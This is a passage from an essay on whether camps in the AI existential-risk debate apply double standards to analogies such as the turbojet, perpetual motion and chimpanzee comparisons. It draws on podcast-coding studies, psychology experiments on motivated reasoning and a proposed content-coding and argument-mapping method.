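The models found seven disagreements between the two men, including three root disagreements. One of the three was whether the history of countermeasures applies to AI. LeCun described a game of cat and mouse in which defenders always get another turn, while Yampolskiy held that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. Yampolskiy's objection is relevant because defenders usually develop a countermeasure after an attack shows them what they need.

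The perpetual motion comparison also has an obvious weakness: the laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, but no known law rules out a controllable superintelligence. Yampolskiy's argument rests instead on the fact that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The models supplied that premise because he had left it unstated. So Yampolskiy, the pessimist, was relying on a track record, just as LeCun was.

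LeCun and Yampolskiy also set different standards for safety. A turbojet is safe enough if it very rarely fails, but Yampolskiy wanted a guarantee that would hold forever, which no turbojet could meet. He could answer that AI has to meet a higher standard because a failed turbojet kills at most a few hundred people. Such unequal demands need not be a double standard, because the difference in harm is a reason for them.

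Each man also rejected one comparison while using others. LeCun denied that AI would share the drive to dominate found in social species, because people would have no reason to build it in. He could consistently accept the turbojet comparison, since engineers design turbojets without giving them such a drive. Yampolskiy used software as a guide to how often complex systems fail, but not to whether people can recover. That is also consistent, since bugs may be equally common in two systems but have very different consequences.

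The models treated the clash between the turbojet and perpetual motion analogies as a result of a deeper disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. This seems doubtful, because Yampolskiy could accept that progress will be gradual and still deny that anyone can guarantee the behavior of a system that rewrites its own code.

### Other analogies in the appendix

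Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the arguments about existential risk by the mechanism they rely on, which produced 38 optimistic groups and 32 pessimistic ones. One of the optimistic groups contains a single speaker, who granted that AI has scary potential, especially in military uses. But this speaker called the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons invalid and concluded that the fatalism it encourages is unwarranted.

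The summary of this argument doesn't mention any difference between AI and nuclear weapons, so readers can't judge whether the objection was good. The speaker also concluded that measured optimism is justified. That doesn't follow, because a failed comparison to nuclear weapons isn't a reason for optimism.

The appendix contains many more mentions of the word "nuclear" than this. Other optimists described nuclear weapons as a more credible threat than AI, or as a danger that AI could help to remove, but neither claim is about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons.

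Analogies to humans are more common. Among the optimistic speakers, five argued that AI will lack the human urge to dominate because natural selection produced that urge, whereas engineers design AI. Two expected advanced AIs to have varied and conflicting goals, as humans do, and so to hold each other in check. Four relied on the safeguards and laws that societies already use to manage other powerful agents. If the same person made the first two arguments, it would be fair to ask why AI's different origin would remove the urge to dominate but not the varied and conflicting goals. The appendix counts the speakers in each group but doesn't name them, so these may have been different people.

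Pessimists disagreed with each other about the analogy to evolution. One argued that competition and selection will shape artificial minds much as they shape living things, and will favor the aggressive ones. Another accepted that designed minds need not have the instincts of evolved ones, a point that optimists often make and that weakens a standard argument for risk. This speaker concluded that an AI's urge to preserve itself depends on how people design it.

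Four pessimistic speakers described creations rising up against their makers, as in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. Two optimistic speakers argued that a century of fiction had taught people to expect this. Fiction's influence may explain why the comparison comes to mind so easily, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

The models once created their own label for analogies, calling a disagreement between two guests, Howard and Reid, "analogical". The researchers reasonably changed the label to "causal", because their scheme sorts disagreements by subject matter. But the models had already labeled the clash between the turbojet and perpetual motion analogies as causal, so a count based on the original labels would still have left out one of the plainest cases of analogy.

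### Why the podcast study gives no rate

The models classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs of opposing conclusions on existential risk as contradictory. This figure does not measure how often people challenged each other's arguments, because the paired speakers may never have met or heard each other's views. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, appeared in separate episodes, and neither of the chains extracted from them contains a reply to the other. Each conclusion also appears in many pairs, so one analogy could contribute to dozens of disagreements.

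Koçak and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether premises were sound. A high rate of disagreement could arise if both sides applied a single standard, if both applied double standards, or if one side had worse analogies.

The summaries also leave out the analogies that matter most for a denominator. If Fridman put a comparison to a guest and the guest changed the subject, the comparison supported none of the guest's conclusions, so there was no reason for the summary to include it. Leaving out Fridman's words makes this omission worse.

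The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" describe conclusions rather than people. The pessimistic catalogue includes the argument that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts from the harm AI does now, which Swoboda and colleagues treat as an argument against worrying about existential risk. The same speaker can also reach both kinds of conclusion. The researchers excluded 40 pairs on existential risk because both conclusions in each pair came from the same person. That made sense in a study of disagreement between people, but those pairs would be a good place to look for people whose standards change depending on the conclusion.

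Researchers who wanted to reuse the interviews would have to return to the full transcripts and add several codes:

- the source case, and what the speaker infers from it about AI
- who introduced the analogy: the guest, Fridman or someone the guest was quoting
- whether the guest accepted it, challenged it, accepted part of it or ignored it
- the reason for any challenge, and whether the guest wanted the analogy to show that something is possible or that it is likely
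- the guest's own view of existential risk, taken from another part of the interview
- how good the analogy is, as judged by people who don't know who offered it

With these codes, researchers could calculate a scrutiny gap and begin to examine how much of it is due to differences in quality. The result would still apply only to people one podcast host chose to invite.

### Metaphor collections

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI catalogue discussed earlier, collects 55 analogies for AI. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it or what side effects it has. He declines to rank them, arguing that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. A test for double standards requires judging when two analogies are equally good, which is hard to do if he is right.

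Maas's notes on policy give more examples of how different sides can use the same source case. In his catalogue, comparing AI to an animal raises questions about empathy, rights and legal responsibility. Ajeya Cotra also used an animal, the chimpanzee, but as a warning. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to arms races and proliferation, which could worry someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely.

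Maas gives a copyright dispute as an example of a "battle of analogies". People suing the makers of AI image generators called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Critics replied that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) lists more classifications, including one that sorts the ways people make AI sound human into eight categories.

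In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 members of the American public, recruited between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the phrase "AI is like". They kept 11,790 answers and identified 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They also used language models to score how warm, competent and human each metaphor made AI seem.

The metaphors and scores together explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People who compared AI to a thief, for example, tended to trust it less. So people's comparisons partly match their attitudes. This resembles selective offering, but they may just have answered honestly. Each person gave one metaphor and judged nobody else's, so a scrutiny gap can't be calculated. Trust in AI products also differs from how likely people think a catastrophe is.

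### Studies of objections

Swoboda and colleagues judge the soundness of three popular arguments against AI existential risk. They set out each argument as premises and a conclusion, and find all three inadequate. But they examine only the skeptics' side and avoid attributing the reconstructed arguments to individuals.

Swoboda and colleagues also draw a disanalogy themselves. One of the three arguments is that guarding against ordinary human failings, such as recklessness and poor judgment, would deal with most of the danger from AI. They object that treating AI like technology in general ignores "profound differences between AI and most other technologies", above all that humanity may get only one chance. Yampolskiy gives a similar reply to the history of countermeasures.

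Another of the arguments is that a superintelligence would preserve humanity because it would need us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. An obvious objection to the analogy is that people need plants and have still cleared a great deal of forest. Swoboda and colleagues answer instead that a superintelligence could probably acquire resources without human help. Because they reject the conclusion without mentioning the plants, a researcher counting challenges would have to decide whether they had challenged the analogy.

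Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes closer to the evidence needed, because it drew on experts' responses to specific arguments. Vael Gates had interviewed AI experts and presented each with standard arguments for existential risk. Field used Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, then turned the nine most common into survey statements. For example, 35% of respondents agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

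Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated how convincing their text was and could say what they found implausible. Their beliefs changed little, and Field found no significant differences between the texts.

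In both the interviews and the survey, every argument about existential risk was an argument for taking it seriously. Skeptics could reject an unwelcome argument, but nobody showed them a welcome one of similar quality. One respondent objected to a text that extrapolated from a trend, because extrapolating Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, in the same way would eventually give us impossibly small transistors. The objection is fair, but we can't tell whether the respondent applied it evenly, because Field didn't also show them a reassuring forecast based on an equally simple trend.

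## Experiments on double standards in other disputes

Since the 1970s, psychologists studying other disputes have run the matched comparisons that Field's survey lacked. They give people evidence of equal quality for and against something they believe, and check whether people rate the evidence higher when it supports their belief. Students, political partisans and experts all do this to some extent. But someone applying a single fair standard can give much the same ratings, which makes the results harder to interpret.

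### Two invented studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper published the best-known of these experiments in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The researchers swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students, so that neither method was always paired with the same finding.

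The students rated how well each study had been done, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people, and they report both sets of ratings in an appendix to *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none | Lead of the welcome study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, original | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
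| 24 opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 supporters, repeat | 4.02 | 0.78 | 3.24 |
| 68 opponents, repeat | −0.56 | 2.25 | 2.81 |

*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes a student who supported the death penalty and praised the researchers for studying "a carefully selected group of states". Another supporter, responding to a study that used the same method but reached the opposite result, found "too many flaws in the picking of the states".

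Supporters had the larger gap both times, but that doesn't show that they were more biased. Suppose everyone in the original experiment, whatever their views, thought the study that found deterrence was 0.65 points better, and both groups added 2.45 points to the study that supported their view. The gaps would be 3.1 and 1.8, as in the table. Comparing two camps' gaps shows which is more biased only if the material on both sides is equally good, and swapping the methods doesn't guarantee that.

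The experiment became famous for a further claim, that reading mixed evidence made both groups more extreme, but this has not held up well. The experiment had no control group and relied on students' own estimates of how much their attitudes had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no repeat that measured attitudes before and after has found the effect. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read on each side, people moved toward the evidence whether or not they liked it. Kuhn and Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that real polarization happens but is infrequent. The uneven ratings are much better established, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them to be substantial in their own experiments, reported in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*.

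So people can call a piece of evidence poor and still change their minds because of it. They can also call it good and not change their minds. The participants in the AI adversarial collaboration hardly changed their forecasts, but we can't infer much from that about how fairly they judged each other's comparisons.

### How people treat arguments they dislike

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, measured scrutiny more directly than ratings do. They gave 54 University of Michigan students 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues, each with a single premise and a conclusion. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it may kill innocent people. The opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person never commits another crime. They told students to judge how well the conclusion followed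 from the premise, not whether it was true.

Averaged over all participants, ratings of the arguments on the two sides were almost equal, at 3.53 and 3.57 out of 7. But on five of the seven issues, students with strong views rated the argument they disagreed with about half as strong as the one they agreed with. They also spent longer reading the argument they disagreed with. The other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, showed no clear difference. Edwards and Smith later asked the students to write down what came to mind about one of the conclusions, and those who disagreed with it wrote many more rebuttals than those who agreed.

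Edwards and Smith explain this by proposing that people deliberately search their memory for ways to undermine an argument that conflicts with their beliefs, but not one that fits them. This is close to what Barnett thinks happened on the podcast, where the Google Maps analogy drew an objection and the chimpanzee analogy didn't.

Students with moderate views leaned the same way on all 14 arguments, but for most arguments the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. MacCoun also notes that researchers have had trouble reproducing uneven ratings among moderates. If the same is true of AI risk, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would probably rate arguments less unevenly than someone at 0.1% or 50%.

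*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports similar behavior in two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 participants. People rated arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent longer on arguments they disagreed with and mostly argued against them. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to pick their own side's, so people may partly choose which analogies they see.

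The effects were larger among participants who knew more about politics. This suggests that expertise may not make people fairer, though the result may have an innocent explanation, discussed below. Taber and Lodge concede that experiments can't show where reasonable skepticism ends and bias begins.

### Experts judging their own subject

Mahoney tested experts in 1977, before the death penalty experiment. According to MacCoun, specialists in behavior modification reviewed versions of a manuscript on whether rewards undermine people's own motivation. Evidence that they do would have been awkward for the specialists' field. The versions described the same method but reported different results. The reviewers judged the method more favorably, and were more willing to publish the paper, when the results suited them.

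The manuscript also contained a typographical mistake that Mahoney had not planned but that was relevant to the technical content. Reviewers were more likely to notice it when they disliked the results. This is better evidence of a double standard than a rating, because the mistake was real.

Plous's experiments, which MacCoun also covers, are closer to the AI debate. He told participants, including professional antinuclear activists and military cadets, about a breakdown at a nuclear facility that had caused no catastrophe. Opponents of the technology felt less safe afterwards, and supporters felt safer. People who argue about AI use near misses in the same two ways, as warnings or as proof that safeguards work. Both readings can be sensible, since a near miss shows that one thing failed and another worked.

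Koehler (1993) compared both sides of a scientific dispute by mailing 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics a questionnaire that asked them to evaluate an invented experiment on extrasensory perception (ESP). It was a ganzfeld experiment, in which a receiver in mild sensory isolation tries to pick out the image that a distant sender is looking at. Koehler varied whether the experiment found an effect and how well its designers had guarded against error, for example by separating the sender from the receiver. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study, 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied, or about 74 and 39 people.

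Both camps gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The skeptics did so more, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant ($p < 0.10$), a qualification that MacCoun's review leaves out. Koehler also analyzed the respondents' written comments. The skeptics were less critical of the well-designed experiment than of the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists were equally critical of both. A researcher could therefore use the ratings to argue that the parapsychologists were fairer, or the comments to argue that the skeptics were.

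The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried something similar with foreign policy specialists. In work published in 1999, and again in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked them to react to invented discoveries in Soviet archives. He varied whether the discovery supported or contradicted a specialist's view of Soviet history. Specialists were readier to doubt the documents, and the motives of the people who had found them, when the discovery contradicted their view. The effect was strongest among those who explained most things by one big theory, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs. Both AI camps probably include hedgehogs.

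### How a fair judge can show the same gap

A good reason to think a conclusion is false is also a reason to doubt the evidence for it. If a bathroom scale shows that an adult weighs nine pounds, for example, it is sensible to conclude that the scale is faulty.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of the studies on some claim are sound, and a sound study gives the right answer 80% of the time. The other half are so flawed that their results are coin tosses. A doubter gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, and a believer gives it 80%. When a study supports the claim, the chance that it is sound is

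$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{supports}) = \frac{0.8p + 0.2(1-p)}{0.8p + 0.2(1-p) + 0.5},$$

where $p$ is the person's prior, the probability they gave the claim beforehand. For a study that opposes the claim, swap $p$ and $1-p$.

| | Doubter (prior 5%) | Believer (prior 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a supporting study is sound | 32% | 58% |
| Chance that an opposing study is sound | 61% | 39% |
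| Gap in favor of the welcome study | 29 points | 19 points |

Both people use the same rule and neither has a stake in the answer, yet each puts more trust in the study that fits what they already believe. The doubter's gap is larger only because 5% is further from even odds than 80% is. Koehler's skeptics may have shown the larger gap for the same reason, if they were more certain that ESP is false than the parapsychologists were that it is real.

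With the forecasts from the AI adversarial collaboration, this formula implies that a skeptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance should think a study predicting one is 29% likely to be sound, and a study predicting none 62% likely. But a pessimist who gives it a 25% chance should also trust the reassuring study more, by 57% to 41%, because even this pessimist thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. So a prior of 25% can't justify judging arguments that catastrophe is likely more leniently. It could justify leniency toward arguments for weaker conclusions that the pessimist does find probable, such as that AI systems will be hard to control.

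The defense doesn't justify using the prior twice. In the example, a supporting study should multiply anyone's odds on the claim by 13/7, whatever their prior, and an opposing study should multiply them by 7/13. After reading one of each, the doubter should still be at 5% and the believer at 80%. But suppose both first mark down the study they find surprising, and then weigh the marked-down study against the same prior. The doubter falls to about 3.5% and the believer rises to about 84%, although the evidence was balanced. MacCoun reports that Lord and his colleagues thought their students made this mistake. They faulted the students for using surprising evidence to strengthen the belief that had made it surprising, not for doubting it.

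Koehler discussed this defense in 1993, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have since applied it to research on political bias. Democrats and Republicans usually differ both in what they already believe about the facts and in what they want to be true, so if they judge evidence differently, either could be the reason. In three studies published in 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and controlled for them statistically. Party loyalty still affected how people judged evidence, but the effect was no larger among more sophisticated reasoners, who relied more heavily on their factual beliefs. The knowledgeable participants in Taber and Lodge's experiments may likewise have been applying what they knew, or thought they knew.

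MacCoun describes a second defense, based on the cost of mistakes. Someone who has to either accept or reject a claim should accept it once its probability passes

$$p^* = \frac{u(FP)}{u(FN) + u(FP)},$$

where $u(FP)$ is how bad it would be to accept a false claim and $u(FN)$ is how bad it would be to reject a true one. If wrongly dismissing a danger is nine times as bad as wrongly accepting it, the threshold is 10%. This is a precise version of the LessWrong commenter's argument that missing a real catastrophe would be worse than fearing a false one.

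According to MacCoun, this second defense covers only yes-or-no decisions and can't justify judging the same evidence to be stronger or weaker. A pessimist can use it to explain why a merely suggestive analogy is enough to call for caution. But if a researcher asks how strong the analogy is, how bad extinction would be shouldn't affect the answer.

Parapsychologists have long argued about open double standards of this kind. George Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, writes that skeptics have almost universally insisted on different standards for psychic phenomena because these would depart so radically from current science. He complains that nobody knows what standard the evidence has to meet. A skeptic about AI risk who asks for extraordinary evidence could answer that complaint by saying in advance how much would be enough, as some did in the adversarial collaboration.

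### Designs that get around the objection

Some experiments separate what people believe from what they want. In his first study, Koehler gave participants weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research. They rated the research more highly when it agreed with their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. This favors the innocent explanation, since participants had no side to defend and a belief was enough to produce the difference in ratings.

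In 1992, Ditto and Lopez did the reverse, giving people a stake without a prior belief. They told students that they had tested positive or negative for a made-up, potentially dangerous enzyme. Students with the bad result were more than twice as likely to repeat the test. Repeating it could be reasonable, because a bad result matters more, but these students also judged the condition to be less serious and more common than the other students did. Wanting to be healthy seems to explain this better than any prior belief.

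In a 1984 experiment, Lord and two colleagues told participants to consider how they would have rated each study if it had found the opposite, and the gap between ratings of welcome and unwelcome studies disappeared. Telling people to be unbiased did not help. Participants with good grounds for trusting the welcome study more could still have rated it higher, so the change suggests that they didn't think the gap was justified, though they may only have wanted to avoid looking inconsistent.

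Edwards and Smith tried to rule out the influence of prior beliefs through their instructions, since a person can think a conclusion is false and still see that it follows from a premise. This works only partly for arguments about policy. Whether the risk of executing innocent people is a strong reason for abolition depends on how much weight someone gives that risk, and opponents of the death penalty probably give it more.

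Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, used sound and unsound arguments about spanking and television violence. They applied signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell the two kinds apart from how readily they call an argument sound. In their first experiment, people's beliefs did not affect how well they distinguished sound arguments from unsound ones, but people were more lenient toward their own side, calling an argument sound more readily when they agreed with its claim. The method needs arguments that are known to be good or bad, and there is no accepted rule for sorting analogies that way.

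Researchers can also have people judge a method before they learn the result, whereas Lord and his colleagues gave students the results first. It is difficult to hide the conclusion of an analogy this way, because anyone who reads that AI is like a chimpanzee can guess what the argument will conclude.

### Whether one side is usually worse

Psychologists have argued over this question most in American politics. In 2019 Ditto and colleagues published *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a meta-analysis of 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. The experiments gave liberals and conservatives matched information that suited one side or the other. Both groups showed about the same moderate bias. The average correlation between whether information suited participants' politics and how favorably they rated it was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives.

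Baron and Jost disputed this in *False Equivalence*. They argued that the choice of experiments favored finding equal bias on both sides, and that many of the experiments measured reasonable use of prior beliefs rather than bias. Ditto and his colleagues replied that the experiments covered the central issues of American politics and gave both sides similar motives and opportunities to be biased. They said they had chosen the designs least open to the objection about prior beliefs.

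The second objection seems the stronger one, and better designs answer it only in part. Researchers can randomly assign which study a liberal reads, but not what the liberal already believes. However, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found an effect of party loyalty after allowing for prior beliefs, so priors don't produce the whole effect. The meta-analysis can't show that the two sides are equally biased on every issue, because an average over many issues can hide large differences that cancel out. One side could therefore be much more biased than the other about AI risk.

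Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) ran an adversarial collaboration between researchers, including Tetlock, who had published on different sides of a related question, whether conservatives, extremists or neither are unusually rigid in their beliefs. The researchers listed 44 ways to measure rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their minds when they see evidence.

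The researchers then built pairs of political claims. In one pair, the first claim was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. They tested the pairs on 2,012 people to find ones that favored neither side overall. In the main studies, with 2,455 and 3,726 Americans, each participant saw one claim from each pair, rated its accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again.

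| Average rise in rated accuracy | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Study 2 | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

Conservatives moved slightly less, and so did people at either extreme. The difference between liberals and conservatives was about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study, less than what psychologists usually call small. About a quarter of the variation came from differences between individual people. Bowes and colleagues agreed on these figures but expected some scholars to read them as support for conservatives being more rigid, and others as support for the two groups being similarly rigid. They recommend asking when people are rigid rather than who is.

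This study doesn't directly measure double standards. Someone who moved only five points, whichever side the evidence supported, would count as rigid despite treating both sides alike, while someone who moved 40 points for a welcome claim and none for an unwelcome one would look quite flexible on average.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the two sides differ, even after several decades of research with far larger samples. A difference that large samples can barely detect would not show up in a comparison of eleven AI pessimists with eleven skeptics.

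### Experiments with analogies

Hardly any of these experiments used analogies. The closest match comes from law, where lawyers argue over whether an earlier case is similar enough to decide the present one. The precedent is the source case and the present dispute is the target. When lawyers "distinguish" a precedent, they offer a disanalogy.

Eileen Braman and Thomas Nelson, in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007), tested whether people's politics affect how similar two cases seem to them. Undergraduates, and in a second experiment also law students, read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute and an earlier case cited as precedent. Participants tended to find the precedent more similar when its outcome supported the result they wanted. Braman and Nelson expected this bias to be strongest for moderately similar cases, because a nearly identical or obviously irrelevant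 precedent leaves little room for interpretation. Most analogies for AI are in that middle range. A chimpanzee, for example, is like a future AI in some respects and unlike it in many others, so anyone who wants to accept or reject the comparison can find reasons to do so.

People may apply double standards even when they have no political stake. In 1999 Holyoak and Simon gave students an invented libel case about a message on an electronic bulletin board. One disputed point was whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The students' opinions on this and the other points shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Similarly, someone who becomes a pessimist for technical reasons might come to find the chimpanzee a better comparison, without wanting AI to be dangerous.

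People may also disagree about similarity without applying a double standard. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that people see similarities through their knowledge and training, so a lawyer may notice a resemblance that other people miss. An engineer and an evolutionary biologist could then disagree about the chimpanzee because they have learned to notice different things. Experiments like Braman and Nelson's can separate this explanation from a double standard by changing the outcome of the precedent but not its facts, because training gives nobody a reason to see more similarity when only the outcome changes.

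These experiments show that the conclusion people prefer can change how good they think an analogy is. They tested mostly students on a few legal disputes, and none compared two organized camps.

### AI experts and forecasters

The participants in the AI debate differ from undergraduates in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

Expertise seems to protect people from bias only within their own field. *They saw a statutory ambiguity*, a blog post by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, describes an experiment in which judges interpreted ambiguous laws. The judges' cultural values did not affect their decisions, while members of the public showed a clear bias. But when Kahan and his colleagues asked the same judges about contested risks, such as climate change and legalizing marijuana, they divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else. Lawyers responded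 much like the judges, and law students fell between the lawyers and the public.

Machine learning researchers may therefore be fairly even-handed about the design of a machine learning experiment. Whether their training helps them decide if AI is more like a new species or a turbojet is less clear. Judges compare cases throughout their careers, and colleagues and higher courts correct them, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on analogies for future AI. Mahoney's reviewers and Tetlock's specialists were judging research in their own fields, so expertise doesn't fully protect against double standards even there.

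Superforecasters have strong records on questions that are resolved within a few years, and building those records required changing their minds often. This is a good reason to expect them to be fairer than students. However, they were scored on the accuracy of their probabilities rather than on whether they treated both sides' arguments alike, and no experiment in this literature has tested them on matched arguments. The existential risk tournament also couldn't reward accurate forecasts about 2100.

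Many people in the AI debate also have more at stake, because they have built careers or public reputations on their view. A student who favors the death penalty loses little by admitting that a study was well done. Velez and Liu, in *Confronting Core Issues*, point out that researchers know little about how people respond to arguments against their most deeply held positions, because most experiments use whatever issues are in the news. Some pessimists and some skeptics hold their views on AI risk that deeply.

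The experimenters also made participants judge everything they read, whereas people in a public debate choose what to answer. The LessWrong commenter who defended uneven pushback said that he and others save their time for conclusions they think are wrong. Such selectivity would widen any gap found in the laboratory. An AI researcher might rate a welcome and an unwelcome analogy equally on a questionnaire but reply only to the unwelcome one in public.

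These experiments suggest that both AI camps would probably show a scrutiny gap, and that it would be largest among people with the most extreme views. They give little reason to expect a much larger gap in one camp than in the other. If skeptics did show a larger gap, their very low forecasts could explain some of it, as in the ESP example. The size of the gap is unknown, because points on a rating scale don't convert into a share of analogies challenged. A three-point difference could come from a small gap in nearly everyone or a large gap in a few people.

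## Counting double standards by content coding and argument mapping

Researchers could measure how often each camp challenges analogies by counting responses to them in what people have already written and said. The usual method is content coding, in which coders follow written rules, called a codebook, to sort passages into categories. Koçak and colleagues used language models to code the Lex Fridman podcast, but had no category for analogies. To measure a scrutiny gap, researchers would need a different codebook, a way to handle analogies that get no response, and probably several thousand responses.

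### Listing the analogies

The researchers would start by choosing texts from venues that each camp uses. LessWrong and the EA Forum would supply plenty of pessimists, while many skeptics make their case in newspapers and on social media. The sample should also include people from each camp writing in the other's venues, so that researchers can distinguish a camp's habits from those of the venues it prefers. Researchers should draw discussions at random from a fixed period, because searching for a word like "disanalogy" would find mostly analogies that somebody had challenged.

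Coders then list every analogy in a text before they read the replies, so that they don't miss the ones nobody challenged. They can't just look for the word "like", because some analogies don't use it. In a 2016 presidential debate, for example, Hillary Clinton argued that anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. In *Annotating Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues (2020) classified this as reasoning from analogy.

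Some comparisons aren't arguments. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, distinguish analogies that only point out a similarity from those that support a conclusion, but they find little consensus about how to tell them apart. Someone who calls a chatbot a parrot might be joking, or might be arguing that it understands nothing. A workable rule is to include a comparison only if the coder can write down a conclusion about AI that the speaker seems to want it to support.

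The coders next record which camp that conclusion favors. Other coders, who haven't seen the analogies, should assign people to camps based on forecasts or statements those people made elsewhere. A coder who did both jobs might assume that anyone who compares AI to a virus is a pessimist and that anyone who criticizes the comparison, as David Manheim did, is a skeptic.

### Coding the responses

For each analogy, coders record who responded, which camp they belong to and what they did. Walton (2014), in *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy*, offers a basis for the categories. He gives three critical questions for testing an argument from analogy:

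- Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the similarity?
- Is the conclusion right in the source case?
- Is there another similar case that leads to a different conclusion?

Five codes cover most responses. The replies in this table are invented.

| Code | Reply to the chimpanzee analogy |
|---|---|
| No challenge | The person discusses something else in the post |
| Bare difference | Chimpanzees are animals, and AI is software |
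| Difference shown to matter | Engineers can test and retrain an AI, so its early behavior is better evidence of how it will behave later |
| Counter-analogy | People also raise golden retrievers, which stay gentle as adults |
| Rejection of analogies as such | Analogies prove nothing about AI |

The scrutiny gap misses unequal demands. A camp might reject analogies it dislikes over any difference at all, but reject those it likes only over differences that matter. Separating relevant differences from mere differences helps detect this.

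Chris Leong doubts that pessimists dismiss analogies in general and then rely on them. To help test this, researchers could take everyone coded as rejecting analogies as such and check how many of them had offered or accepted one elsewhere.

None of the five codes fits a dispute about the source case itself, such as Blake's doubt that any society had ever tried to make cockroaches extinct, so that objection needs its own code. Other objections will also need new codes. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) cites a study in which Walton found that 37.1% of a collection of political arguments fitted none of the fourteen types he had chosen. Researchers should therefore test the codebook on a small sample and revise it before the real count.

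People can also accept an analogy only in part. Walton discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which music lovers kidnap you and connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect yourself. But Walton notes that you had no choice about being there, so the analogy applies only to women who had no choice about becoming pregnant. His objection limits the conclusion without defeating the analogy, and a yes-or-no code for "challenged" would not distinguish it from an objection that rejects the analogy entirely.

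### What an argument map adds

An argument map is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack others. Walton notes that people can attack an argument's premises, its conclusion or the step from one to the other. A coder drawing a map has to decide which of these an objection attacks, and can then check whether the same objection would defeat an analogy that the critic accepts.

Take Ajeya Cotra's objection to comparing AI with Google Maps. A coder could map it like this:

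1. Write out the analogy. Google Maps does what its designers want, and future AI will be a similar tool, so future AI will do what its designers want.
2. Attach the objection. Programmers wrote Google Maps by hand, but nobody writes an AI's behavior that way. This attacks the step from Google Maps to AI.
3. Restate the objection as a general rule. For example, a comparison fails if behavior has different origins in the two cases.
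4. Apply the rule to analogies that Cotra accepts. A chimpanzee inherits its drives, so the chimpanzee comparison fails too.

The result depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A coder could equally say that a comparison fails if somebody specified the source's behavior line by line, which would exclude Google Maps but not the chimpanzee. It is unclear from Cotra's words which rule she had in mind, so a coder who wants to find a double standard can usually write a rule broad enough to produce one. To guard against this, two coders should write the rule separately, before they know which other analogies the critic accepts.

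Walton and Hyra argue that nobody can evaluate an analogy from an argument map alone, because the standard of proof depends on what the speaker is trying to do. Cotra, for example, used the chimpanzee only to show that something is possible. Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may be arguing that AI is dangerous or arguing for a treaty, and an objection to one argument may not affect the other. Walton and Hyra add that coders often have to supply unstated premises from common knowledge. A coder who sympathizes with one camp may supply better premises for its analogies.

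### Rating quality with the conclusion hidden

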